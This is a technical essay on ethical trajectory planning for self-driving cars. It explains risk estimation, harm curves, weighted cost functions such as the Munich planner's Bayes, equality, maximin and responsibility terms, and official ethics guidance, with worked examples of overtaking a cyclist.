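# Ethical path planning for self-driving cars: optimisation, verification, and the limits of fixed weights and rankings

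## How a self-driving car chooses a path, and where ethics enters

Path planning is the part of a self-driving car's software that chooses where the car will go over the next few seconds, and how fast. This choice also affects how risk is divided among people on the road. A car that swings wide around a cyclist makes the cyclist safer and an oncoming driver a little less safe. Ethical path planning is the attempt to make this division of risk explicit in the software, so that engineers, regulators and the public can see how the car weighs one person's safety against another's.

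Some engineers program the car to add up the risks to everyone nearby for each possible path, multiplying each risk by a weight for how much it counts, and to drive the path with the lowest total. Others write rules in a strict order of importance. Inspectors can read both kinds of software, and mathematicians can prove some things about them, but people choose the weights and the order in advance. Goodall (2014) pointed out in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* that a human driver chooses how to crash in the moment, whereas a programmer makes that choice for an automated car months or years before.

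### From sensors to a trajectory

Self-driving software commonly works in stages. In the perception stage, it uses cameras, radar, laser scanners and other sensors to identify what is around the car and where each thing is. In the prediction stage, it estimates where every other road user will be in the next few seconds. The planner then generates candidate trajectories and chooses one to drive. A trajectory specifies the car's position and speed at each moment, so two trajectories can follow the same line on the road and differ only in how hard the car brakes.

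Every stage involves some uncertainty. Geisslinger, Poszler and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Driving Ethics*, trace the planner's uncertainty to noisy sensors and areas hidden from view, to mistakes about what or where an object is, and to the unknown intentions of other people. In an example from Goodall (2016), *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, the planner must decide whether to change lanes given 90% confidence that a pedestrian is on the pavement ahead, a 70% chance that she will run into the road, and 98% certainty that the blind spot is clear.

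*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a planner with public code that illustrates the last stage. A neural network predicts the most likely path of each road user, with a bell-shaped spread of probability around it. The planner samples many trajectories and computes the risk each one poses to every road user, defined as the probability of a collision multiplied by the estimated harm to that person. It sorts the trajectories into four levels of validity, scores those in the best level available, and picks the one with the best score. The car follows that trajectory for one time step, then the planner repeats the process. Some risk has to be acceptable, because a planner that allowed none might never pull out into traffic, a failure roboticists call the freezing robot problem.

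Moral choices enter before the planner starts. A perception network gives a probability for each class of object, and a separate rule uses those probabilities to pick a class. The standard rule picks the most probable one, which amounts to treating every mistake as equally bad. In *What Should AI See?*, Chan, Dardashti and colleagues (2022) work through a case in which the network gives 60% to "street" and 40% to "dog", so the standard rule picks "street". Suppose engineers instead count overlooking a dog as twice as bad as reporting one that isn't there. The expected loss is then 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 for "street" and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for "dog", so the software reports a dog. If engineers weight overlooking people heavily enough, the car will miss almost nobody, but it will also brake for many things that are not people. Chan and colleagues note that the German, European and international ethics recommendations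 do not explicitly mention this choice. That seems a gap, since a planner cannot make room for a cyclist whom the perception system has classified as road.

### Cost functions, rankings and constraints

A cost function is a formula that gives each trajectory a number, and the planner picks the trajectory with the lowest one. The function usually has terms for several aims. In the 2022 planner, these are safety, mobility (arriving soon) and comfort (no violent braking or swerving). Safety and mobility often conflict because lower speeds are safer. Each term is multiplied by a weight, which sets how much it counts.

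Someone has to choose these numbers, and the results can look odd. Goodall reproduces a table from a Google patent about a car stuck behind a truck, which could move left for a better view of the traffic light. The inventors gave hitting a pedestrian a magnitude of 100,000 and losing the current camera view a magnitude of 10. Multiplied by their probabilities, 0.001% and 10%, both give a penalty of 1. The figures are only illustrations, but any planner that adds up penalties needs figures like them, and they determine how it weighs very different things against each other.

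A strict ranking, or lexicographic order, avoids having to set how much of one goal to trade for another, because a lower goal counts only when all higher ones are tied. Goodall cites a scheme by Gerdes and Thornton in which the car avoids pedestrians and cyclists first, other vehicles second and objects third. No reduction in damage to vehicles or objects, however large, can make up for even the slightest worsening in the top goal. Rulebooks, which are sets of rules with a priority relation among them, develop the same idea.

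Either approach can include constraints. A hard constraint may never be broken. If "stay on the road" is one, the planner rejects every trajectory that leaves the road, however well it scores otherwise. A soft constraint may be broken at a penalty, so a planner might leave a cyclist less room than it prefers if the alternative were bad enough. Sometimes every available trajectory breaks a hard constraint. The 2022 planner deals with this by setting a maximum acceptable risk, which it may exceed only when no trajectory stays below it. When it does exceed that maximum, it ignores comfort and mobility and considers only risk. In Geisslinger and colleagues' example, overtaking a cyclist would exceed the maximum, so the car stays behind.

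### From trolley problems to everyday risk

Public discussion of these choices has mostly started from the trolley problem, which the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967. In this thought experiment, a runaway tram will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the self-driving car version, a child runs into the road in front of a tunnel, and the car must either hit the child or the tunnel entrance, which would kill the car's occupant.

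Geisslinger and colleagues give three reasons why the trolley problem fits driving badly. Its deaths are certain, while a planner has only probabilities. It offers two options, while a car can choose from a continuous range of trajectories. It also often leaves out how the situation arose, which affects who should be held responsible. Goodall worries that critics who find trolley cases far-fetched can use them to dismiss the ethics of automated driving altogether, but he still values them as stress tests. For example, a car that simply maximised overall safety and had to hit one of two motorcyclists would always choose the one wearing a helmet, which many people would call unfair.

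Another reply, from engineering, is that the car should just brake in a straight line. Davnall argues that this is always the least risky course in a trolley-like case because of how tyres grip. According to the 2021 paper, this argument fails when the obstacles are at different distances from the car, because the shortest braking distance is then not necessarily the best solution.

Goodall and the Munich group turned to risk management, which starts from ordinary driving. When a car is between a cyclist and a truck, moving towards the truck raises the risk to the car's own occupants, while moving towards the cyclist raises the risk to the cyclist, who would be hurt much worse in a collision. Almost every such drive ends without injury, but the car still has to choose its position in the lane, how closely to follow the vehicle ahead, and when to overtake. Goodall argues that a small imbalance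 in these choices leads to actual crashes once software repeats it across a whole fleet.

His example is another Google patent, in which a self-driving car in the middle lane of a motorway has a large truck on its left and a small car on its right. The self-driving car shifts towards the small car, presumably because a crash with it would be less severe. This may well reduce total harm, but over millions of miles drivers of small cars would have slightly more crashes and truck drivers slightly fewer, and nobody asked for their consent. This is, if anything, a harder question than the trolley problem, because it comes up all the time and has no single identifiable victim.

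Manufacturers have a reason to favour their customers. In a survey that Geisslinger and colleagues cite, most people judged cars that minimise total harm to be the most moral, but preferred to ride in one that would protect them above all else. The European Union set a precedent for preventing this kind of favouritism when it banned bull bars, the metal frames on the front of some cars, because they endanger people outside the vehicle. But a preference for occupants is harder for a regulator to see than a bull bar, because it may be in one multiplier among many.

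### What official guidance asks of planners

Planner designers cite two expert panels most often on ethics. Germany's transport minister appointed the first, the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, which set out twenty rules in *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017). Under its rules, authorities should license automated cars only if they promise less harm than human drivers cause. The cars should drive defensively and pose as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users, meaning pedestrians, cyclists and others not protected by a vehicle body. If harm is unavoidable, the software must accept damage to property or animals to prevent injury to people. It must never distinguish between people by age, gender or physical or mental constitution.

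In a planner, the priority of people over property is a ranking, and the ban on personal features limits what may enter the cost function. The commission knew that its ranking was crude, because damage to property can also hurt people, for example if a tanker spills its oil or a city loses power. It adopted the rule anyway because it judged that engineers could implement it and that it would do the most good in most cases.

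The commission is less settled on how the number of victims should count. It says that programming that reduces injuries overall "may be justifiable", provided that it lowers every road user's risk equally before anyone knows who the victims will be. It compares this to compulsory vaccination, which is in everyone's interest beforehand even though it harms a few. It still considers it wrong to sacrifice one person to save several. The members could not fully agree on cases where several people are already in danger and the only question is how many to save, and they recommended further study.

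In *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020), the European Commission's expert group went further on fairness, asking that no category of road user end up at greater risk than under a benchmark of conventional driving. Each new model or software update must pass this test separately, and cleaner air or lighter traffic cannot compensate for failing it. The group also wants cars to correct existing inequalities. If cyclists suffer a disproportionate share of deaths for the time they spend on the road, cars may have to slow down near them or give them more space, even if other people get less, as long as total harm to those other people does not rise. The group sees traffic rules as a means to safety and wants regulators to study when a car may break one. It treats dilemmas as a limit case of risk management. If the car has distributed risk properly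 all along, and no reasonable earlier action would have prevented the dilemma, the group considers its behaviour in the final second acceptable by default.

The two documents are somewhat at odds. The German reasoning about numbers of victims depends on lowering everyone's risk equally, while the European group wants the largest reductions for those who are worst off now. A planner's designer has to choose between these aims or blend them, and neither panel says in what proportion. Neither the German rules nor the European recommendations on risk specify a weight, a maximum acceptable risk, a passing distance or a penalty for a few seconds of delay. Bonnefon and colleagues even leave it to manufacturers, policymakers and researchers to define the safety metrics and benchmarks together, and warn that conclusive injury statistics may take decades to collect.

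Newer official texts do not appear to fill this gap. The accounts cited here describe no rule for how a manufacturer should divide the remaining risk between a passenger and a cyclist. China's science ministry issued an ethical guideline in July 2025 under which systems should minimise harm to humans as far as possible in unavoidable accidents, according to *Navigating Ethical Course of Driving Automation* (Wang, 2025). *New guidelines pave the way for ethical automated driving* (Li, 2025) reports that this priority covers people both inside and outside the vehicle. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving. Manufacturers must show that a system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human, according to *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (WAM, 2026). A UN session report from March,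 carried by GlobalAutoRegs, describes the drafts as relying more on audited safety management, a documented safety argument and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests. An official of the responsible working party expected the rules to enter into force in January 2027, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

### Optimisation and verification

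Optimisation means searching for the best trajectory by a given standard, usually the lowest cost. It returns an answer whenever there is at least one candidate, but that answer can be bad because all the candidates were bad or because the standard was. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a model of the system has a stated property, for example that the planner never selects a trajectory that passes a detected cyclist at less than a set distance. The proof covers only the stated property.

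Success at optimisation does not guarantee success at verification, or vice versa. Engineers could prove that a planner always finds the lowest-cost trajectory even though its cost function gives cyclists almost no weight. A planner could also stay within every proved limit and still pick a needlessly dangerous trajectory. People have to decide what the weights and limits should be.

### An example: overtaking a cyclist

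The following example and its numbers are invented. A self-driving car is behind a cyclist on a two-lane road, and another car is coming the other way. The planner can choose from three trajectories.

| Option | Risk to the car's occupant | Risk to the cyclist | Risk to the oncoming driver | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: wait behind the cyclist | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0 | 20 s |
| B: overtake wide | 0.006 | 0.002 | 0.006 | none |
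| C: overtake close | 0.001 | 0.012 | 0 | none |

Harm runs from 0 (none) to 1 (the worst possible), so a risk of 0.012 could mean a 1.2% chance of the worst harm or a 12% chance of harm rated at 0.1. Real risks are far smaller. By the 2009 figures that Goodall compiled, vehicles in the United States travelled about 160,000 miles per crash. A real planner would also compare many trajectories between B and C, but this example uses only three so that readers can do the arithmetic by hand.

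## Estimating how likely and how severe a collision would be

In the overtaking example, the cyclist's risk was 0.012 if the car passed close and 0.002 if it passed wide. To calculate such a risk, a real planner has to estimate the collision probability and the harm about ten times a second. Planners with hand-set weights and planners trained by trial and error can both use these estimates, so errors in them can affect either kind.

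### From predicted positions to a collision probability

Geisslinger (2024), in *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, explains how the Munich planner gets its probabilities. A neural network called Wale-Net takes in up to two seconds of a road user's past positions, the positions of others nearby and an image of the road layout. For each tenth of a second ahead, it gives an expected position and a normal distribution (a bell curve in two dimensions) around it. The collision probability at that moment is the share of the distribution that falls inside the space the car plans to occupy:

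p ≈ ∫∫ f(x, y) dx dy, taken over the car's rectangle

Here f is the probability density of the other road user's position. Because a vehicle has length, the planner uses three such densities, one each for the vehicle's middle, front and rear.

A one-dimensional example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose the cyclist's sideways position at the moment of passing has a standard deviation of 0.75 m. If the car leaves a gap of 0.9 m, they touch if the cyclist drifts at least 1.2 standard deviations towards the car, which has a probability of about 11.5%. Widening the gap to 1.5 m, or two standard deviations, lowers the probability to 2.3%. The result also depends heavily on the standard deviation. If the network predicted 0.4 m instead of 0.75 m, the probability at the 0.9 m gap would be 1.2%, roughly a tenth of the earlier figure.

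Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) used Wale-Net in their simulations for *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* and found that it often made physically impossible, overconfident predictions, particularly for the first moments ahead. Whenever a prediction exceeded an acceleration limit, they replaced it with one from a simple model that assumes constant speed and turning rate.

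Geisslinger points out another source of underestimates. The normal distribution extends past the edge of the road, so it places some of the probability where no vehicle could be and too little on the road. The planner also counts a collision only if the two shapes overlap at a given moment. It therefore treats a person's possible position on the far side of the car as safe, even if the person could get there only by going through the car. Geisslinger accepted this to keep the computation fast.

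Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, take a different shortcut in EthicAR, a planner trained by trial and error. It sets the collision probability to zero unless the outlines of the car and the other road user overlap when both follow their expected paths. If they overlap, it calculates the probability as e^(−D²/2), where D is the distance between the two positions in standard deviations. This saves a lot of computation, but in the cyclist example the expected paths never touch, so the 0.9 m pass and the 1.5 m pass would both count as free of risk. For cyclists and pedestrians, Li and Okhrin also take the path that the person went on to follow in the recording and add random noise, but a car on a real road doesn't have that information.

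### From an impact to a harm score

The harm estimate starts from the change of speed that a collision forces on each party, written Δv. A person in a vehicle that loses 50 km/h in an instant is in far more danger than one in a vehicle that loses 5. For road user 1 in a collision with road user 2, Geisslinger and colleagues use:

Δv₁ = m₂ / (m₁ + m₂) × √(v₁² + v₂² − 2·v₁·v₂·cos α)

The masses m are in kilograms, the speeds v are in metres per second, and α is the angle between the two directions of travel. The square root is the speed of one party relative to the other, and the fraction in front gives the lighter party the larger change in velocity. The formula follows from conservation of momentum if the two bodies stick together on impact. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) uses the same simplification for crashes between cars.

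A logistic function, which is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, then converts Δv into harm:

H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁·Δv − c_area))

The coefficient c₀ sets how large the speed change must be before harm rises, c₁ sets how steeply it rises, and c_area adjusts for the part of the vehicle that takes the impact. Geisslinger and colleagues fitted the coefficients to the Crash Report Sampling System, a database of American crashes kept by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration.

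The outcome they fitted was an injury rated 3 or higher on the Maximum Abbreviated Injury Scale (MAIS3+). *Momentum-Based Access and Speed Control for Improved Safety in Heterogeneous Road Networks* (2025) describes this as a medical scale that rates a person by their worst injury, from minor (1) to life-threatening (5). H is therefore the probability that a collision causes at least a serious injury, and multiplying it by the collision probability gives the chance that the person is seriously injured. Geisslinger and colleagues say they deliberately avoid ruling on whether death is worse than a lifelong disability, but a single cut-off at 3 is a ruling of sorts, because it puts a badly broken leg and a death in the same category.

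They fit separate curves for protected people, such as those in cars and trucks, and unprotected people, such as pedestrians and cyclists. At the same Δv, the curve for unprotected people predicts more harm. *Benefit evaluation of V2X-enhanced braking in view obstructed crossing use cases* (2025) found a similar pattern in the German crash database GIDAS. It fitted logistic curves using impact speed, and the curve for cyclists was steeper than the one for cars and higher throughout.

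For protected people, the first fit to the American data rated a crash on the driver's side of a car as worse than the same crash on the passenger's side, because the driver's seat is occupied more often. This would have biased a planner towards hitting the passenger's side. Geisslinger removed the bias by making the two sides symmetrical.

The formula leaves out age and sex because the ethics panels rule out treating people differently on such grounds. Injury researchers do use these factors, and *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States* (Monfort and Mueller, 2025) gives formulas for pedestrians of different ages and sexes. Leaving them out makes the estimate less accurate. A frail pedestrian gets the same harm score as a robust one, although the same impact would probably hurt the frail one more.

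### The cyclist example with numbers

The paper does not include its fitted coefficients. For details of the regression, Geisslinger's dissertation cites a student thesis, listed as a bachelor's thesis in the notes to the public code, TUMFTM's *EthicalTrajectoryPlanning*. The calculation below therefore uses the published formulas and units with invented coefficients: c₀ = 5 for everyone, c₁ = 0.3 for the cyclist and 0.2 for the car's occupant, and c_area = 0. With these values, the chance of a serious injury is 50% at a speed change of 60 km/h for the cyclist and 90 km/h for the occupant.

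A 1,500 kg car travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) overtakes a cyclist riding at 5 m/s in the same direction. The cyclist and bicycle together weigh 90 kg. The relative speed between the car and the cyclist is 10 m/s.

| | Cyclist | Car's occupant |
|---|---|---|
| Change of speed | 1,500 / 1,590 × 10 = 9.4 m/s | 90 / 1,590 × 10 = 0.57 m/s |
| Harm | 1 / (1 + e^(5 − 2.83)) = 0.10 | 1 / (1 + e^(5 − 0.11)) = 0.0075 |
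| Risk, 0.9 m gap (11.5%) | 0.012 | 0.001 |
| Risk, 1.5 m gap (2.3%) | 0.002 | 0.0002 |

The 0.9 m row gives the figures for option C, the close pass. The 1.5 m row gives the cyclist's risk in option B, where most of the occupant's risk comes from the oncoming car.

Slowing down reduces the risk almost as much as leaving more space. If the car made the close pass at 10 m/s, the cyclist's harm would fall to 0.027 and the risk to 0.003, not far above that of the wide pass at full speed. If the car and cyclist collided at a right angle at their original speeds, the harm would be 0.37.

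The occupant's figure is less trustworthy. A logistic curve never reaches zero, and with these coefficients it gives a harm of 0.0067 even when Δv is zero. This minimum accounts for almost nine-tenths of the occupant's harm in the table. Geisslinger mentions the flaw but doesn't expect it to matter, because two objects at a standstill do not collide. However, a car that hits a cyclist also hardly changes speed, and the curve is inaccurate when Δv is that small. The error overstates the danger to people inside the car, by an amount that depends on the real coefficients.

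### Choices inside the risk figure

Risk changes over the course of a trajectory, and the planner, like EthicAR, keeps only the highest value of p × H. Adding up the risk at each moment would be wrong because the moments are not independent. A cyclist who is riding straight now will most likely still be riding straight a tenth of a second later. If a car spent three seconds beside a cyclist with a collision probability of 2.3% at each of the 30 time steps, treating the steps as independent would give a total of about 50%. Taking the maximum gives 2.3%, and the true figure is somewhere in between. With the maximum, however, three seconds beside the cyclist count as no riskier than half a second, so the risk estimate does not favour passing quickly.

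The Munich planner accounts only for uncertainty about where other people will go. It leaves out errors in detecting and locating them, and errors in the car's own steering and braking. In Goodall's lane-change example, the software assigned a 90% probability to there being a pedestrian on the pavement, and the Munich planner cannot account for the 10% chance that there wasn't one. Geisslinger calls a full treatment of uncertainty important but outside the scope of his work.

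The harm curve also depends on the crashes used to fit it. American crash records reflect American vehicles and roads, and police do not hear about every minor collision. *Pedestrian fatality and impact speed squared* (2017), a study of French data, weighted its sample to correct for mild injuries that police under-report. Without such a correction, a curve overstates the danger of collisions because some minor ones are missing. The French model also fitted better with the square of the impact speed, which tracks the energy of the crash, whereas the Munich formula uses Δv unsquared.

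Monfort and Mueller argue that a risk curve is useful only if its data represent the vehicles now on the road. In the 202 American pedestrian crashes they studied, a higher front end made injury more likely. The Munich formula includes a vehicle's mass but not its shape, so a low saloon and a tall pickup of equal weight get the same score. The German study had too few crashes in one impact zone to fit a curve, so that zone had to be merged with another. Fitted curves can also be inconsistent with each other. According to *Momentum-Based Access and Speed Control*, above 85 km/h an American curve for injuries of any severity no longer fits well with the curves for severe injuries, although every severe injury belongs in both.

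An error that affects one group of road users is worse than one that affects everyone equally. If the harm curve were 20% too high for everyone, the planner would still rank trajectories in the same order by risk alone, though it would give too much weight to risk compared with delay and could reject trajectories whose true risk is acceptable. If predictions are too confident only for cyclists, the planner will pass them too closely, even if it distributes the computed risks fairly.

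### Whose estimate of the risk?

Tolksdorf and colleagues argue that a car should not estimate everything from its own point of view, as it has so far, because the same encounter can carry a different risk for each party. The parties may differ in how severe a collision would be for them, as with the cyclist and the car, and in how uncertain they are about the situation. When a self-driving car overtakes through another driver's blind spot and cuts in, it may know precisely where both vehicles are, while the other driver does not know it is coming.

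They say that the Munich planner accounts for neither the difference in severity nor the difference in uncertainty. This seems wrong about severity, since the planner's formula gives the cyclist and the occupant very different harm scores, but it is right about uncertainty.

To test the idea, they built a planner that uses model predictive control. It optimises a few seconds ahead, carries out the first step and plans again. It balances progress along a route against one of three risk costs. The egoistic cost counts only the risk to the self-driving car, the altruistic cost counts only the risk to others as seen from their side, and the collective cost is the average of the two. All three add up risk over the planning period, so here a risk that lasts longer counts for more.

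The simulations covered 683 scenarios: 547 at T-junctions, 71 with merging traffic and 65 from recordings of an American motorway. Each scenario ran once with the egoistic planner and three times each with the collective and altruistic planners, assuming that other drivers had low, moderate or high uncertainty about what the car would do. Compared with egoistic planning, collective planning raised the car's own risk cost by 7.5% to 8.7% and lowered the risk cost for each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%. Altruistic planning had the highest total risk because it put the car in considerable danger without consistently protecting others much better than collective planning did.

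The planners also drove differently. In one left turn at a T-junction, the egoistic planner went ahead of an approaching car, while the other two stopped and let it pass. In one merging scenario, the collective planner accelerated into a narrow gap when other drivers could predict its movements well, and dropped back to a larger gap when they could not. The average distances travelled, in metres, show how much progress this caution cost:

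| Planner | Others' uncertainty | T-junction | Merging | Motorway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egoistic | not used | 52.3 | 92.6 | 109.0 |
| Collective | low | 51.7 | 94.2 | 108.2 |
| Collective | moderate | 51.8 | 93.8 | 108.9 |
| Collective | high | 52.0 | 91.6 | 109.5 |
| Altruistic | low | 51.2 | 99.7 | 101.4 |
| Altruistic | moderate | 47.8 | 94.1 | 107.8 |
| Altruistic | high | 46.4 | 91.0 | 110.0 |

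Collective planning reduced the distance travelled by at most about 1% compared with egoistic planning, and in merging traffic the car sometimes travelled further. Altruistic planning reduced the distance by up to 11% at T-junctions. When uncertainty was high there, the car also came closer to other vehicles, with the closest one 3.6 m away on average, compared with 4.1 m under egoistic planning.

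The result is encouraging, but the test favoured collective planning because its main measure was the collective risk that this planner minimises. The percentages refer to computed risk, not to crashes or injuries. The other vehicles followed fixed paths whatever the car did, so the simulation could not show whether a surprised driver would brake or swerve. Tolksdorf and colleagues set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand because models that estimate it are still at an early stage. They also simplified how speed affects the severity of a collision for the other party, and expect a better severity model to widen the differences between perspectives. That would matter most for cyclists and pedestrians, but these scenarios included only vehicles.

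## Adding up risks with fixed weights

Once the planner has estimated each person's risk for each trajectory, it must use those estimates to choose one trajectory. The Munich planner does this with a weighted sum. Geisslinger and colleagues described the method in the 2022 preprint and published it in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023.

### Sampling and sorting trajectories

The planner starts from a reference path, which follows the lane centres to the destination. It describes each position by the distance along this path and the sideways offset from it. It then picks several offsets and several speeds that the car could have in two seconds, and connects the car's current state to each combination with a smooth curve. Five offsets and five speeds give 25 trajectories. Geisslinger tried looking more than two seconds ahead, but this took more computing time and brought no significant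 improvement.

Next, the planner sorts the trajectories into four levels of validity:

1. valid
2. invalid because the risk exceeds the maximum acceptable risk
3. invalid because the trajectory leads to a collision even if everyone moves as expected
4. physically impossible, for example because the car would have to turn too sharply

If the best available level is "valid", the cost function is:

J_total = w_risk·J_risk + w_mobility·J_mobility + w_comfort·J_comfort

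At any lower level, J_total is just J_risk.

The maximum acceptable risk, R_max, controls manoeuvres more directly than any other part of this scheme, although the planner may exceed it when no trajectory stays within it. In the cyclist example, a limit of 0.01 on each person's risk would rule out C, the close pass, because the cyclist's risk is 0.012. A limit of 0.005 would also rule out B and leave the car waiting behind the cyclist. At 0.0005 no option would qualify, so the planner would compare all three again on risk alone, and the car would still wait.

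Geisslinger shows the effect with a car behind a slow scooter on a country road, with a line of trucks oncoming. Without a limit, the car overtakes, because the penalty for driving below its target speed outweighs the risk. With R_max set to 10⁻⁷, it stays behind the scooter, although it has no programmed rule about overtaking or following distance. This works only if the planner looks far enough ahead. With a horizon of one second instead of two, it may start a manoeuvre before it can detect the danger.

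Geisslinger and colleagues point out that authorities already set such limits implicitly, through speed limits and rules on safe distances. *Maximum Acceptable Risk as Criterion for Decision-Making in Autonomous Vehicle Trajectory Planning*, a 2023 follow-up by Geisslinger and three colleagues, bases its approach on the risk-benefit analysis that regulators use when they approve medicines.

### The four terms of the risk cost

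The risk cost combines four principles. For n people, where Rᵢ is person i's risk and Hᵢ is the harm to that person in a collision, the corrected formula in Geisslinger's dissertation is:

J_risk = w_B·J_B + w_E·J_E + w_M·J_M − (w_B/n)·J_R

| Term | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| J_B (Bayes) | (R₁ + … + Rₙ) / n | average risk |
| J_E (equality) | sum of \|Rᵢ − Rⱼ\| over all pairs, divided by n(n − 1)/2 | average difference in risk between two people |
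| J_M (maximin) | (largest Hᵢ)^γ, with γ ≥ 1 | worst possible harm, however unlikely |
| J_R (responsibility) | r₁R₁ + … + rₙRₙ, with each r from 0 to just under 1 | risk to people who are responsible for the danger |

The planner uses several terms because each of the first three can give absurd results alone. Average risk does not depend on who bears it. In their 2021 paper, Geisslinger and colleagues show that a planner using only the equality term would choose two certain deaths over a 1% chance of a trivial injury to one person, because the two people who die face the same risk of 1. A planner using only the worst-harm term would choose near-fatal injuries for a whole crowd over a 1% chance of one death, because that term does not account for probability or the number of victims.

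According to a published comment that Tolksdorf and colleagues mention, the planner takes some of these principles out of context, and the principles can directly oppose each other. The second objection is true, but such conflicts are also the reason for combining the principles. Still, the weights determine the outcome whenever the principles conflict.

The responsibility term r lowers the weight of a person's risk if that person caused the danger. The planner calculates the area that each road user can physically and legally reach. If a collision could happen only outside a cyclist's area, for example where the cyclist would have to break a traffic rule to be, the planner treats the cyclist as responsible. Drivers of motor vehicles always get a small value of r, however well they drive, because their vehicles bring more danger into traffic. Geisslinger and colleagues do not say how large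 r should be for any given violation. They also concede that a planner cannot tell a careless pedestrian from one who is running for their life.

Equation 7 of the 2022 preprint misprints this part of the formula. It ends in −w_B·J_B where the text describes J_R, so the last term would cancel the first and average risk would drop out. Replacing J_B with J_R in that term leaves another problem, because the preprint divides J_B by n but not J_R. With three road users, anyone with r above 1/3 would count negatively, and the planner could lower its cost by putting that person in more danger. The dissertation corrects this by dividing the responsibility weight by n as well. Each person's contribution to the average is then (1 − r)·R, which is never negative.

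### The cyclist example with two terms

The example is easiest to solve with only the average-risk and equality terms. The worst-harm term needs harm figures for a head-on crash, which the example does not include. It would also have the same value for a 0.9 m gap to the cyclist as for a 1.5 m gap, because the gap changes the probability of a collision but not the harm.

For C, the three risks are 0.001, 0.012 and 0. Their average is 0.0043. The differences between the pairs are 0.011, 0.001 and 0.012, which average 0.008. The same calculation for all three options gives:

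| | A: wait | B: overtake wide | C: overtake close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average risk | 0.0007 | 0.0047 | 0.0043 |
| Inequality | 0.0007 | 0.0027 | 0.0080 |
| Cost with both weights at 1 | 0.0013 | 0.0073 | 0.0123 |

With equal weights, the wide pass (B) easily beats the close pass (C). On average risk alone, C would win, because B adds more danger for the two drivers than it removes for the cyclist. B's average risk is 0.00033 higher than C's, but its inequality is 0.00533 lower, a difference 16 times as large. C therefore beats B if the equality weight is below 1/16 of the average-risk weight.

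Waiting has by far the lowest risk cost, but it takes 20 seconds longer. The difference between A and B is 0.0060, so the car waits if the planner gives each second of delay a weight below 0.0060 / 20 = 0.0003, and overtakes if the weight is higher. This weight is part of the mobility term, and it probably affects the cyclist more than any of the ethical weights.

The number of people nearby also changes the result. Geisslinger and colleagues divide the risk term by this number to keep it on the same scale in light and heavy traffic, but they do not divide the delay term. Suppose the car also detects 27 people who are in no danger under any option. The weight on delay at which the car stops waiting falls from 0.0003 to about 0.00006 per second, although the risks to the cyclist and the two drivers are unchanged. With a fixed weight on delay, the car would therefore overtake more readily on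 a busy street.

With equal weights, the planner can also lower its cost by endangering the safest person, even if nobody benefits. Raising the lowest risk in a group adds 1/n of the increase to the average but subtracts 2/n of it from the inequality term, so this can happen whenever the equality weight is more than half the average-risk weight. For example, if the close pass also exposed the oncoming driver to a risk of 0.001, its cost would fall from 0.0123 to 0.0120. A responsibility value above zero makes this more likely, because it reduces how much the person's risk counts in the average but not in the inequality term.

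### What no weighting of individual risks can do

A simpler planner might give each person a weight, add up the weighted risks and choose the option with the lowest total. Such a planner can never choose some options, whatever the weights are. Suppose the options expose two people to risks of (1, 0), (0, 1) or (0.6, 0.6). With weights a and b, the totals are a, b and 0.6(a + b). The smaller of a and b is at most 0.5(a + b), so the planner never chooses the balanced option.

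On a graph with one person's risk on each axis, the straight line between the two lopsided options passes through (0.5, 0.5), and the balanced option lies on the far side of that line from zero. A weighted sum can select an option only if no straight line between two other options passes between it and zero, so no weights select the balanced option. If the balanced option were at (0.4, 0.4), equal weights would select it.

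People could reasonably disagree about whether (0.6, 0.6) is the better choice, since its total risk is higher. But an engineer who prefers it cannot make the planner choose it by adjusting a and b.

The equality term lets the planner choose the balanced option because the absolute difference between two risks is not a weighted sum of them. Each lopsided option has an average risk of 0.5 and an inequality of 1, while the balanced option has an average of 0.6 and an inequality of 0. The planner therefore selects the balanced option when w_E is more than a tenth of w_B.

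The worst-harm term can do the same, but only if the options differ in harm. If every collision is certain and the harms are 1 and 0.6, the balanced option wins once w_M is more than a quarter of w_B (with γ = 1). If the 0.6 instead means a 60% chance of the worst harm, the largest harm is 1 in all three options, so the term makes no difference.

The same limit applies when the planner adds the risk cost to the cost of delay. In the cyclist example, a fourth option might be to wait 12 seconds for a better gap and then overtake at a risk cost of 0.005, which is safer than B and faster than A. The planner would never choose this compromise, because A has a lower total cost when the weight on delay is below 0.0003 per second, and B does when it is above. It could choose the compromise if a maximum acceptable risk ruled out B and the weight on delay were high enough to make waiting the full 20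 seconds unattractive.

### The test in 2,000 scenarios

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the ethical planner in 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection of simulated traffic situations. They compared it with a selfish planner, which considers only the risk to its own car, and a standard planner with no risk terms. As an example, they gave the ethical principles equal weights. Among the 100 highest risks for each group, the car's own risks were similar under the ethical and selfish planners, but the risks to others, especially vulnerable road users, were clearly lower under the ethical planner.

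Geisslinger's dissertation repeats the comparison with weights from a survey: 0.53 for average risk, 0.12 for equality and 0.35 for worst harm. It also tests each principle alone. The table shows the total harm score across all simulated collisions. Since a harm score is the probability of a serious injury, a total of 15 means about 15 expected serious injuries. The dissertation includes vulnerable road users in its totals for all third parties, so the table subtracts them to show the two groups separately.

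| Planner | Own car | Vulnerable road users | Other third parties | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical (survey weights) | 9.48 | 1.50 | 4.23 | 15.21 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 3.41 | 3.16 | 15.54 |
| Standard | 12.30 | 7.75 | 8.63 | 28.68 |
| Average risk only | 9.32 | 1.58 | 4.00 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 0.89 | 4.61 | 20.24 |
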